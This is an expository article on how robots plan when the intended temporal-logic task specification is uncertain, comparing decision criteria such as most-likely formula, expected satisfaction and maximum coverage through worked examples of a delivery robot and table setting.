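# Planning and acting under uncertainty about an inferred temporal-logic specification

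## The decision problem: one agent, several candidate rules

An agent plans under an uncertain specification when it understands its environment but does not know exactly what task a person wants done. This problem arises when a robot or software agent infers its task from examples or ordinary language, which usually fit more than one precise rule. Work on this problem uses formal logic to state the rules precisely and combines it with the theory of decisions under uncertainty.

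*Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019) introduces the problem with a robot that learns to set a dinner table by watching people do it. In every demonstration, the plates go down before the cutlery. This order may be a social convention, which would make any other order wrong, or it may be a coincidence. The demonstrations don't settle which, but the robot still has to set the table. If it treats the order as binding, it can't put down a fork while it waits for a plate, even though that may be allowed. If it ignores the order, it may set the table wrongly every time.

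### Traces and temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, is a notation for rules about what happens over time. Its formulas are built from atomic propositions, which are statements that are true or false at any given moment, such as "the robot is in the corridor". A labelling function lists the propositions that are true in each state of the environment. The state changes as the robot acts, and the sequence of truth values from one execution is called a trace.

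For example, three propositions could describe a delivery robot's behavior: c for "the robot is in corridor c", s for "the robot scans the parcel" and d for "the robot hands over the parcel". A run in which the robot scans, travels and then delivers could produce the trace {s}, { }, { }, {d}, where each pair of braces holds the propositions true at one step.

Formulas combine propositions with "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and operators that refer to time. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, give the standard definitions, of which these matter most here:

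- F p, read "eventually p", holds if p is true at the present step or some later one.
- G p, read "always p", holds if p is true at the present step and every later one.
- p U q, read "p until q", holds if q is true at some step from the present on and p is true at every step before that one.

The until operator is the basic one. F p is short for "true U p", and G p is short for ¬F ¬p. The formula p U q requires q to happen, so ¬d U s, "no delivery until a scan", is false on a trace that contains no scan, even if the robot never delivers anything. In Shah, Li and Shah's version, q must come true strictly later than the present step, and p must still hold at the step where q comes true. The delivery example uses the standard version, under which a scan at the first step counts.

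Pnueli's logic applies to infinite traces, which suit a server that should run forever but not an errand that ends. A finite-trace version keeps the same syntax, as *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) explains, and changes only the traces to which the formulas apply. In the definition given in *Multi-Property Synthesis* (2026), the step at which q comes true must lie within the trace. A deadline then needs no special treatment, because F d is false if the trace stops at the deadline and d has not occurred.

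### Prohibitions and achievements

*A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017) uses prefixes to describe formulas that can fail or succeed at a definite moment. A bad prefix for a formula is a finite beginning whose every continuation violates the formula, and a good prefix is one whose every continuation satisfies it. A formula is safe if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix, and co-safe if every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix. G ¬c, "never enter corridor c", is safe because a single step into the corridor violates it, whatever happens afterward. F d is co-safe because it is satisfied once the handover happens. The negation of a safe formula is co-safe, and vice versa. For example, the negation of "never enter corridor c" is "eventually enter corridor c".

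The safe part of a formula is what the agent must avoid, and the co-safe part is what it must achieve. Shah, Li and Shah restrict their candidates to formulas that join a safe part and a co-safe part with "and". This covers most errands, which involve getting certain things done while avoiding others.

Without a deadline, no finite trace can violate an achievement, because the robot might still complete it later. With a deadline, achievements and prohibitions can both be judged by the time it passes. A robot violates a prohibition by doing something at an identifiable step, but it fails an achievement by running out of time. Ordering rules combine the two. "No delivery until a scan" requires a scan, which is an achievement, and forbids delivering an unscanned parcel, which is a prohibition. The rule is formally co-safe, but an early delivery violates it immediately.

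### Policies, beliefs and satisfaction vectors

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. A textbook MDP also has a reward that defines which outcomes are good. Here the reward is missing because the agent does not know which formula it should satisfy.

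A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, in the light of what has happened so far. The history matters because temporal formulas look backwards. Whether the robot may hand over the parcel now can depend on whether it scanned the parcel ten steps ago, and its present position does not reveal that. (The standard remedy is to add to each state a record of what every formula still requires, which gives a product MDP.)

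The agent's belief is a probability distribution over a finite set of candidate formulas. The distribution gives each candidate's probability of being the true formula, which is the one the human intends. This definition makes the strong assumption that the set includes the true formula. If it doesn't, the agent can weigh the candidates perfectly and still do the wrong thing.

Each policy has a satisfaction vector, which lists, for each candidate, the probability that a run under that policy satisfies it. The idea comes from work on systems with several requirements at once. Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, describe a tiny MDP with two goals and three actions. One action reaches goal 1 with probability 0.6 and never reaches goal 2, so its vector is (0.6, 0). The other two actions have vectors (0, 0.8) and (0.5,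 0.5). An agent that picks among the actions at random can obtain any weighted average of these vectors. Etessami and colleagues had in mind a designer who wants both goals, for instance that a server eventually answers every request from each of its two clients. An agent that has to satisfy only one formula, but does not know which, can use the same vectors.

### Where a belief comes from

An agent that learns from demonstrations usually assigns probabilities to candidate rules with Bayes' rule. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, build candidates from a template of conditions that must always hold, subtasks that must be completed and orderings between subtasks. They give each formula a prior probability and update it according to how well the formula fits the demonstrations. When a demonstration satisfies both a strict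 and a loose formula, the update favours the strict one, and each additional clause doubles its likelihood. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, estimate the probability of a specification by adapting a method for inferring rewards from behaviour. When the agent receives instructions instead, the candidates can come from grammatical ambiguity. Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, take the sentence "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A" and keep every plausible parse. If "while avoiding A" applies only to "reach C", the robot may cross A on its way to B. If it applies to the whole sentence, the robot must avoid A throughout. Their program adds up the parser's scores for each distinct formula and normalizes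 the totals, which gives 0.68 for the narrow reading and 0.32 for the wide one.

These numbers should be treated with some caution. Suppose two candidates for the dinner table are identical except that one contains the clause "plates before cutlery". Every demonstration with the plates first doubles the odds of the stricter candidate, so five of them multiply its odds by 32, even if nobody intended that order. Something similar happened with real data. After 71 table-setting demonstrations, the most probable formula under one of the priors that Shah, Kamath and colleagues tried required the fork to go down before the spoon. The true specification contained no such rule, but people had violated it in only four of the 71 demonstrations. In their settings, each violation offset roughly four conforming demonstrations, so the four violations offset about sixteen of the other 67.

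Language-based beliefs have a different weakness. The probabilities that Fushimi and colleagues report reflect the parser's preferences, and their case studies check only that the right readings appear on the list. One of their instructions tells the robot to reach B and then C, each within a time limit, "while avoiding A". The program gives 0.99 to the reading in which A is off limits only after B and 0.01 to the reading in which it is off limits throughout, which is more confidence than most listeners would have. Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, ask a language model the same translation question several times and use the frequencies of its answers as a coarse measure of confidence. Because such models often give wrong answers with high confidence, they calibrate the frequencies on examples with known answers, and consult a second model or the user when several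 answers remain. Their method outputs a single formula, so the planner does not receive a belief over possible formulas.

### The delivery example

The following example is small enough to work through by hand. A robot must deliver a parcel before a deadline, and a missed deadline counts as failure. It has three candidate formulas:

- Candidate 1, with probability 0.55, requires only delivery: F d.
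- Candidate 2, with probability 0.30, adds that the robot must never enter corridor c: F d ∧ G ¬c.
- Candidate 3, with probability 0.15, further adds that there must be no delivery before a scan: F d ∧ G ¬c ∧ (¬d U s).

The corridor is off limits under candidates 2 and 3, so the probability that the robot must avoid it is 0.45. The probability that the robot must scan the parcel is 0.15.

The robot has three plans to choose from. Their satisfaction vectors are the rows of this table.

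| Plan | Candidate 1: deliver | Candidate 2: and avoid the corridor | Candidate 3: and scan first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route through the corridor | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Long route | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Long route with scan | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The short route always gets the parcel delivered on time, but breaks the corridor rule if there is one. The long route avoids the corridor, but the robot is late in one run out of five. Stopping to scan takes more time, so the robot is late in two runs out of five, but every on-time run satisfies all three candidates.

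Each candidate here contains the one before it, so a trace that satisfies candidate 3 also satisfies the other two. The numbers in a row therefore cannot rise from left to right under any policy. The two readings of the "while avoiding A" sentence are nested in the same way. Candidates need not be nested; for example, one could require the corridor and another forbid it.

The same number in a vector can also represent different events. On the long routes the robot never enters the corridor, and the shortfalls of 0.2 and 0.4 are all missed deliveries. The short route scores zero under candidate 2 because the robot breaks a prohibition in every run. The long route scores zero under candidate 3 because the robot breaks a prohibition in 80 percent of runs, by handing over an unscanned parcel, and delivers nothing in the rest. A person who minds a late parcel much less than a robot in a forbidden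 corridor needs more information than the vector contains.

### Ranking the vectors

The robot could ignore the probabilities if one plan were at least as good as the others under every candidate, but none of the three is. The short route is best if candidate 1 is true, the long route is best if candidate 2 is true, and only the long route with scan can succeed if candidate 3 is true. Randomizing does not remove this conflict, because tossing a fair coin between the short and the long route gives the vector (0.9, 0.4, 0), halfway between the vectors of the two routes.

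A decision criterion ranks satisfaction vectors, usually with the help of the belief. For a single known formula, a higher probability of satisfaction is better. For several candidates, there is no single right way to extend this ranking, and Shah, Li and Shah propose four criteria: plan for the most likely candidate, satisfy as many candidates as possible, weight each candidate by its probability, or drop the least likely candidates up to a chosen level of risk. They write each criterion as a score for an individual trace, with +1 for a formula that the trace satisfies and −1 for one that it does not. Over many runs, a policy that satisfies a formula with probability p has an average score of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 for that formula. This average increases with p, so their scores also rank policies by their satisfaction vectors.

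### Other kinds of uncertainty

Robots face many sorts of uncertainty, and some of the neighbouring research uses the same words for different things.

The MDP already accounts for uncertainty about the world's dynamics. The long route succeeds with probability 0.8 because doors jam and lifts are slow, and knowing the true formula would not change that. Tumova and colleagues survey planning methods for noisy sensors, outside disturbances such as ocean currents, and physical contact that is hard to model. These methods all assume that the formula is known. When sensors are noisy, "belief" normally means a distribution over states of the world, such as the robot's possible locations. *Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming* (2026) uses the word this way, and its simulated robot detours through regions where it can gather better information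 before committing itself. Such a detour would not help the delivery robot, because measuring corridor c more precisely would not show whether the human minds the robot going in. To learn that, the robot needs evidence about the human, such as another demonstration or an answer to a question.

Uncertainty about sensor labels is uncertainty about which propositions are true. In *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments*, Taheri and Aksaray (2025) study a robot that knows it must visit region 1 and then region 2 but has only probabilities for where those regions are. The delivery robot would be in this position if it knew that corridor c was forbidden but could not tell which corridor was c.

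This case can look almost identical to a belief over candidate formulas. In *Reinforcement Learning of Action and Query Policies with LTL Instructions*, Hatanaka, Yamashina and Matsubara (2023) give a robot one known instruction: go to a and then b, or go to c and then d. Its event detector reports that it has just reached a with probability 0.8 and c with probability 0.2. The robot now has a distribution over two formulas, each describing what may remain to be done. The instruction itself is certain, but the distribution changes with each new detection. Hatanaka and colleagues point out that in the setting of Shah, Li and Shah, the belief stays fixed while the robot acts. Sensor errors can also corrupt the recordings from which an agent learns its task. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, allow for corrupted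 recordings and still return a single formula.

Conflict between known rules is a different problem from uncertainty about what the rules are. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) considers a car that cannot obey every traffic rule at once and briefly breaks a minor one to get past a parked vehicle. The rules are known, and the planner only needs to determine which one takes priority. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) attaches a penalty to each rule and minimizes the penalties incurred. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses a rulebook, a set of rules with an order of priority, and measures how badly a trajectory breaks each one, for example by how many metres the car strays into the next lane.

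A belief differs in meaning from a set of weights of this kind, though the arithmetic can look the same. Candidate 3's probability of 0.15 is the chance that the human requires a scan. It doesn't measure how much a missing scan would matter, since the scan could be a formality or the only check that keeps a dangerous package out of the building.

Outside the laboratory, these uncertainties tend to occur together. *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (2026) considers a robot in an unfamiliar building that is unsure both what is around it and what would count as success, and finds that an exact joint belief over the two is intractable. The robot in the delivery example, by contrast, is uncertain only about the human's intention. It knows the odds of arriving late on each route and always knows whether it is in corridor c.

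## When one plan can satisfy every candidate, and when none can

The delivery robot needs a decision criterion because each of its plans does badly under some candidate. In many other tasks, an agent can satisfy every candidate at once without finding out which is true. Whether it can depends on how the candidates are logically related and on what the environment allows.

### Candidates as sets of traces

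A formula separates wanted behavior from unwanted behavior, as Tumova and colleagues note, so the set of traces that satisfy it can stand in for the formula itself. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, define specifications this way. Joining two formulas with "and" then means taking the intersection of their sets, which contains the traces that satisfy both. Two different candidates can be related in three ways:

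- They are nested if every trace that satisfies the stricter one also satisfies the looser one. The three delivery candidates are nested.
- They overlap if some traces satisfy both, but each also accepts traces that the other rejects. "Visit the kitchen" and "visit the office" overlap.
- They are incompatible if no trace satisfies both, like "enter corridor c at some point" and "never enter corridor c".

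With three or more candidates, checking them in pairs is not enough. Suppose one candidate requires the robot to reach the kitchen before the office, another the office before the lab, and a third the lab before the kitchen. Any two of these rules are compatible, but no trace satisfies all three, since the robot can only be in one room at a time.

A program can work out these relations. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues had 930 candidates for a simulated robot that had to recharge without touching lava. They translated each formula into a Boolean formula and used a SAT solver, which checks whether any assignment of truth values makes a Boolean formula true, to find out which sets contained which. Because the results depend only on logic, they carry over to any environment with the same propositions, but they don't show what the robot can do in a particular one. "Deliver the parcel" and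 "never enter corridor c" are compatible formulas, but if the corridor is the only way to the customer, no plan satisfies both.

### The case where every criterion accepts the same plan

Suppose some policy satisfies the conjunction of all n candidates (all of them joined with "and") with probability 1. Any run that satisfies the conjunction satisfies each candidate, so the policy's satisfaction vector is (1, 1, …, 1). No probability can exceed 1, so no other policy does better under any candidate. It follows that the policy is optimal under every criterion. Write bᵢ for the belief in candidate i and pᵢ for the probability that the policy satisfies it:

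- The most-likely criterion considers only the entry for the most probable candidate, which is 1.
- Expected satisfaction is the sum of the products bᵢpᵢ. With every pᵢ equal to 1, this is the sum of the beliefs, which is also 1. (Shah, Li and Shah call this criterion "minimum regret".)
- Maximum coverage adds up the pᵢ without weights and gets n, the highest possible total.
- Minimax regret compares each pᵢ with the best that any policy could achieve for that candidate. Both are 1, so every regret is zero.
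- A chance constraint limits the probability of breaking the true rule. That probability is the sum of bᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is zero here and so meets any limit. Dropping unlikely candidates first makes no difference, since the policy satisfies all those that remain.

The proof doesn't depend on the probabilities the agent assigns to the candidates, so an agent with such a policy can do what the human wants even if those probabilities are badly wrong, provided that the true formula is among the candidates. If it isn't, a robot that visits every room just in case may enter one that the person wanted it to stay out of.

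A similar result holds when success is only nearly certain. If a policy satisfies the conjunction with probability 1 − ε, it satisfies each candidate with probability at least 1 − ε. Its expected satisfaction is within ε of the maximum, and none of its regrets exceeds ε. When ε is 0.01, the choice of criterion hardly matters. In the delivery example, candidate 3 is the conjunction, and the best plan for it gives an ε of 0.4, which is large enough that the criteria can favor different plans.

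Which other policies are optimal depends on the criterion. If a policy with the vector (1, 1, …, 1) exists and every candidate has nonzero probability, then only policies with that vector are optimal under expected satisfaction, maximum coverage and minimax regret. Under the most-likely criterion, any policy that is certain to satisfy the most probable candidate is also optimal, regardless of whether it satisfies the others.

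If the delivery example has no deadline and every late parcel arrives eventually, the vectors become (1, 0, 0) for the short route, (1, 1, 0) for the long route and (1, 1, 1) for the long route with scan. The route with scan is now optimal under every criterion. But the most-likely criterion, which is based on candidate 1 alone, ranks all three routes equally. A planner that breaks ties by speed would send the robot through the corridor, despite a probability of 0.45 that the corridor is off limits.

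The deadline was therefore the only reason that no plan could satisfy all three delivery candidates for certain. Chance can have the same effect without a deadline. In the small MDP of Etessami and colleagues, the formulas "eventually reach goal 1" and "eventually reach goal 2" are logically compatible, but they conflict because no action is certain to reach either goal. Candidates can also conflict when they are logically incompatible or when the agent weighs action costs against satisfaction.

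### Four synthetic cases

Shah, Li and Shah compared their criteria in a toy world with five states: a starting point in the centre and four corners named T0, W0, W1 and W2. The agent can move to any corner from any other state. There is no deadline, so only the relations between the candidates can cause a conflict. They trained agents with Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state.

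In case 1, the candidates are nested and the strictest is also the most probable. *Notions of Safety with Uncertain Specifications* (Shah and Shah, 2019), a poster on the same work, gives an example with places labeled W0, W1 and W2. The candidates are to visit all three in that order (probability 0.8), to visit all three in any order (0.15), or just to visit W0 (0.05). All the criteria lead the agent to follow the strict order. The most-likely criterion satisfies every candidate here only because the most probable formula happens to imply the others.

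This arrangement may be common when agents learn from demonstrations. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues prove that, under their model, when all the formulas in a nested series fit the same demonstrations, the strictest is the most probable. An agent acting at random would satisfy the strictest formula least often, so demonstrations that satisfy it are the hardest to attribute to chance.

Case 2 is also nested, but here the loosest candidate is the most probable. The most-likely criterion produces runs that satisfy that candidate and perhaps no others. Expected satisfaction and maximum coverage still produce runs that satisfy the strictest one. Suppose the probabilities from case 1 are reversed, so that "visit W0" has 0.8 and the strict order has 0.05. With the +1 and −1 scores weighted by belief, visiting only W0 scores 0.8 − 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.6. Visiting all three in the wrong order scores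 0.9, and the strict order scores 1. Even a candidate with probability 0.05 determines the agent's behavior, because the agent can satisfy it without violating any other candidate.

The chance-constrained criterion drops the least likely candidates up to a risk level δ. In case 2, the agent starts with the strictest candidate and relaxes toward the loosest as δ increases. The paper says this happens as risk tolerance "is decreased", but the word should be "increased", because by the paper's definition a higher tolerance drops more candidates.

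As in case 2, the candidates in the delivery example are nested and the loosest is the most probable. In the toy world the agent can follow the strictest rule with no downside, but each extra precaution makes the delivery robot late more often.

The three overlapping candidates in Case 3 all require the agent to avoid T0. One also requires a visit to W0 (probability 0.4), another a visit to W1 (0.25), and the third a visit to W2 (0.35). The agent trained on the most-likely criterion always visited W0 and sometimes visited the other places. Under maximum coverage and expected satisfaction, the agent visited all three places, in every possible order. With δ = 0.3, the chance-constrained criterion drops the W1 candidate, and the agent always visited W0 and W2 but not necessarily W1.

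Visiting all three places is certain to satisfy the true formula. Visiting only W0 satisfies it with probability 0.4, and visiting W0 and W2 satisfies it with probability 0.75. Since extra visits carry no penalty here, there seems to be no reason to skip any.

The two criteria agreed in the experiment only because visits carried no penalty. Suppose each visit instead subtracted 0.3 from the score. Under expected satisfaction, the agent would still visit W0 and W2, which add 0.4 and 0.35, but not W1, which adds only 0.25. Shah and Shah's poster divides the coverage score by the number of candidates, which puts it on the same scale as expected satisfaction. Each visit then adds one third, so under maximum coverage the agent would still visit all three places.

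### When the candidates are incompatible

In case 4, no trace satisfies every candidate. The intended candidates, taken from the poster and translated into the paper's labels, are "visit W0 and never W2" with probability 0.15, "visit W1 and never W2" with probability 0.05, and "visit W2" with probability 0.8. The agent can satisfy the first two together by visiting W0 and W1 and avoiding W2, but then it violates the third. The paper prints the same formula for the 0.05 and 0.15 candidates, although according to its text one requires W0 and the other W1. The paper's version also forbids T0 in all three.

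These are the scores of the possible runs that avoid T0 and visit at least one of the other places:

| Places visited | Maximum coverage | Expected satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| W0 and W1, never W2 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 0.15 + 0.05 − 0.8 = −0.6 |
| W0 only | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | 0.15 − 0.05 − 0.8 = −0.7 |
| W1 only | −1 + 1 − 1 = −1 | −0.15 + 0.05 − 0.8 = −0.9 |
| W2, with or without the others | −1 − 1 + 1 = −1 | −0.15 − 0.05 + 0.8 = 0.6 |

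Under maximum coverage, the agent therefore goes to W0 and W1, where it satisfies two candidates with a combined probability of 0.2 and violates the candidate with a probability of 0.8. Under expected satisfaction or the most-likely criterion, it goes to W2. The trained agents behaved as expected from the scores.

If the agent is trying to follow one hidden rule, maximum coverage gives a bad answer here. Its answer also depends on how the candidates are listed. If the first two formulas really were identical, as the paper prints them, listing them separately would count the same rule twice. Merging them into one candidate with probability 0.2 would leave one candidate on each side, and maximum coverage would rank a rule with probability 0.2 equal to one with probability 0.8.

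Shah, Li and Shah recommend maximum coverage for a different situation, where each candidate comes from a different expert and the aim is to satisfy as many experts as possible. Each candidate is then someone's actual requirement, so counting them equally makes more sense.

### What it costs to follow the strictest candidate

When candidates are nested and the strictest one can be satisfied, every criterion accepts a plan that satisfies it. Shah, Kamath and colleagues make a similar point about learned rules, writing that extra ordering constraints "over-constrain the problem, but do not induce incorrect behaviors". Such constraints don't stop a finished run from satisfying the true formula, but following them can still make the run less efficient.

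Satisfying every candidate can reduce the variety of ways a robot does a task. The table-setting task that Shah, Li and Shah used to test their criteria has eight objects, three of which must go down in a fixed order, which leaves 6,720 valid orders. Adding the unintended rule that the fork goes down before the spoon would halve the number to 3,360, and a candidate that fixed the entire order would leave just one. Fewer orders make the robot less adaptable. For example, if the fork is missing, a robot that follows the unintended rule can't place the spoon either. Shah, Li and Shah found a trade-off between variety and rule-breaking on this task. However, *Interactive Robot Training for Complex Tasks*, an MIT dissertation, reports that policies planned for many candidates satisfy as much of the belief as they can and still produce distinct valid executions.

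The robot may also do unnecessary work. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) describes a robot that must put down a bowl and must not put down a fork. With probability 0.3, it must also place a plate before the bowl. Under expected satisfaction, placing the plate first scores 1 and placing only the bowl scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The robot therefore always places the plate, although there is a 70 percent chance that it isn't required. Overlapping candidates can waste even more effort. In case 3, the agent visits three places when, according to its belief, the human asked for only one.

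Demonstrations can introduce limits that have nothing to do with the task. In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) consider an expert who controls a robot with a joystick that has to be switched between modes, which breaks each movement into segments. A robot that imitates the expert copies these segments. Their robot instead explored beyond the demonstrations, using them only to measure progress, and found shorter and smoother paths. Their method learns rewards instead of formulas, but a learner of temporal rules could similarly mistake a demonstrator's habit for a requirement.

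Inference and planning can together make this problem worse, because the inference methods described here favour strict formulas that fit the demonstrations, and a planner that tries to satisfy every candidate then follows the strictest of them. Shah, Wadhwania and Shah suggest that several identical demonstrations can make a learner confident in a formula with too many constraints. Research on learning constraints from experts has a similar problem. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) warns that treating an action as safe to the extent that it resembles the expert's may make the agent very conservative. Another approach in that field looks for the smallest set of constraints that best explains the demonstrations, which tends to make the agent less conservative.

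When time is short, following unnecessary rules can also make the agent fail at its task. Only a candidate with a probability of 0.15 requires the delivery robot to scan the parcel, but always scanning doubles the robot's chance of being late compared with taking the long route without scanning.

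## Acting on the most likely formula

The simplest way to use a belief is to pick the most probable candidate and plan as if it were certainly true. This most-likely criterion ranks policies only by their probability of satisfying that candidate, so the other entries in the satisfaction vector don't affect the ranking.

In the delivery example, candidate 1 is the most likely formula, with probability 0.55. It requires only delivery, and only the short route is certain to deliver in time, so the robot takes that route. The short route satisfies the true formula only if candidate 1 is true, so the robot succeeds with probability 0.55. With probability 0.45, it enters a corridor that the human wanted it to avoid. The robot would make the same choice if candidate 1 had probability 0.95 or 0.35, as long as no other candidate were more likely.

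### Reasons to plan for a single formula

Most systems that translate instructions into temporal logic output the single most likely formula, as Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *SCP-NL2TL*, and planners usually accept only one. A single formula also seems practical because a person can read it and a program can verify plans against it. The automaton, a state machine that tracks what the formula still requires, stays small.

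The evidence on readability is discouraging. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people formulas that constrained one team's moves in a game of capture the flag. Participants judged whether each formula was valid, meaning that every plan that satisfied it would win, and were right 45 percent of the time on average. Half of the formulas were valid, so approving every one would have scored about 50 percent. Participants were usually right about the valid formulas and usually wrong about those that allowed the team to lose. Putting the symbols into English made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods did better, but were just as confident when they were wrong.

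This bias toward approval is a problem for a robot that shows a person its most likely formula, because the person may not notice that a constraint is missing. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people several formulas and asking which one is valid. A robot can do this only if it has kept more than one formula. The test Siu and colleagues used was harder than reading a formula. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), by Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, found that people with some training in LTL were fairly good at translating formulas into English and made more mistakes translating English into formulas. An expert may therefore understand what a formula means without seeing everything it permits.

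Verification works well, but it only checks the plan against the formula. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that translates an instruction into LTL and then constructs a controller for it. In tests on correctly translated instructions, every controller it built satisfied its formula. However, the language model Claude Opus 4.7 had translated only 48 percent of the robot instructions correctly. A controller built from a wrong translation could pass the same check and still do the wrong task. To catch such errors, the program translates the formula back into English for the user to confirm, so the guarantee depends on the user noticing the mistake.

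One advantage of acting on a single formula is that the robot can use existing LTL planners, including those that Sundarsingh and colleagues list for known, unknown and changing environments. A robot with a whole belief over formulas has fewer tools, but Shah, Li and Shah show how to convert the belief into an ordinary MDP with a reward, which standard reinforcement learning algorithms can solve.

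Using only the most likely formula also makes the planning problem smaller. For the table-setting task, the automaton for the most likely formula has 193 states, while the one for all 25 candidates has 3,025. The task environment has 256 states, so the planner has to consider up to 49,408 combinations for the most likely formula and up to 774,400 for all 25. Shah, Li and Shah recommend the most-likely criterion when computing power or time is short and the belief consists of a few likely formulas and many unlikely ones. In their own experiment, a desktop computer could handle the larger problem, and the robot that planned with only the most likely formula broke the true ordering rule in 8 of 20 runs.

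### A winner with little support

The most probable of 25 candidate formulas could have a probability just above 0.04. In the table-setting belief, the true formula was only the fourth most likely, so its probability was at most 0.25, and the most-likely criterion excluded it. Shah, Kamath and colleagues found that, under one of their priors, the true table-setting formula was always among the five most probable. That is a good result for the learning method, but it may not help a planner that uses only the top formula.

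Planning for the most likely formula does no harm, even if its probability is low, when the plan also satisfies the other candidates. It is also the right choice when no two candidates are compatible and some plan is certain to satisfy the most likely one. Each run can then satisfy at most one candidate, so a plan's probabilities of satisfying each candidate add up to at most 1. The plan's chance of satisfying the true formula is the average of these probabilities weighted by the belief, so it can't exceed the largest belief. Planning for the most likely formula reaches this limit, even if the limit is only 0.04. The criterion goes wrong when a different plan could have satisfied several of the other candidates together.

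A high probability can also mislead if it comes from a language model. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 translate each instruction five times and counted how many of the answers were equivalent. For instructions in signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL with explicit time limits, 37.5 percent of the translations were wrong even when the repeated answers agreed. A belief based on those answers would have given the wrong formula a probability of 1. Their method therefore also compares the formula with the instruction and can decline to output anything. Some instructions have no single right translation, and 114 instructions in the benchmarks they used appear with conflicting reference formulas.

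### A permissive winner

In the delivery example, the robot breaks the corridor rule even though the other two candidates both include it. Candidate 1 is more probable than those two combined, but the criterion doesn't require this. If the three probabilities were 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the corridor would be off limits with probability 0.60, and the robot would still drive through it, because the criterion compares whole formulas and doesn't add up the probabilities of those that share a rule.

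Whether a permissive formula ranks first depends partly on how the learner scores candidates. Shah, Kamath and colleagues compared their clause-counting score, which favours strict formulas, with one that scores all formulas that fit a demonstration equally. In a simulated navigation task, the second score gave more probability to simple formulas that fitted every demonstration but left out much of the task. A planner that used only the top formula would have ignored real constraints.

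Favouring strict formulas does not reliably prevent this. In the table-setting data, the most likely formula after 30 demonstrations left out an ordering rule that people had to follow. In other cases, the most likely formula includes an unnecessary rule, like the one about the fork and the spoon. A robot using the most-likely criterion acts on either kind of mistake because it considers no other formula.

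### Equivalent formulas that split their probability

Two formulas are equivalent if exactly the same traces satisfy both. For example, G ¬c ("always outside the corridor") is equivalent to ¬F c ("never eventually in the corridor"). Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, give several other cases, including "eventually eventually p", which means the same as "eventually p", and "always p and always q", which means the same as "always both p and q". A learner or translator that treats each written form as a separate candidate splits the probability of one rule among its forms.

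This can change the winner. Suppose the delivery robot has the following belief:

| Candidate as written | Probability | Probability after merging |
|---|---|---|
| F d | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| F d ∧ G ¬c | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| F d ∧ ¬F c | 0.25 | (same formula as above) |
| F d ∧ G ¬c ∧ (¬d U s) | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Without merging, F d is the most likely candidate at 0.30, so the robot takes the short route, which satisfies the true formula with probability 0.30. However, the two middle rows express the same rule, and their combined probability is 0.50. Merging them makes that rule the most likely candidate, so the robot takes the long route. If the true formula is F d or the merged candidate, the long route satisfies it in 80 percent of runs, so the robot succeeds with probability 0.8 × (0.30 + 0.50) = 0.64. Merging more than doubles the robot's chance of success, although the evidence about what the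 human wants has not changed.

### Merging equivalent formulas

The remedy is to group equivalent formulas, add up their scores and only then choose a winner. Fushimi and colleagues do this when they translate instructions into STL. Their method has three stages:

1. A parser analyses the grammar of the sentence and keeps up to 40 possible parse trees, each with a score.
2. Fixed templates turn each tree into a draft formula. "Reach X" becomes "eventually X", "avoid X" becomes "always not X", and "while" becomes "and". The tree determines which parts of the sentence each operator covers.
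3. The program discards incomplete drafts and rewrites the others in a standard form. Drafts with the same standard form become one candidate, whose score is the sum of theirs.

The third stage stops a formula from losing just because several parse trees lead to it. "Reach B within 10 seconds while avoiding A" has only one sensible meaning, and the program returns one formula for it. An ambiguous sentence should still produce several. The two readings of "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A" become these formulas, where the subscript gives the time window in seconds:

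- Narrow reading (0.68): F₍₀,₁₀₎ B ∨ (F₍₀,₁₀₎ C ∧ G₍₀,₁₀₎ ¬A)
- Wide reading (0.32): F₍₀,₁₀₎ (B ∨ C) ∧ G₍₀,₁₀₎ ¬A

The symbol ∨ means "or". A shortcut through A to B satisfies only the narrow reading. A timely detour around A to either B or C satisfies both readings, and a run through A that reaches only C satisfies neither. The most-likely criterion selects the narrow reading and so allows the shortcut to B, even though there is a 0.32 probability that the person wanted the robot to stay out of A altogether.

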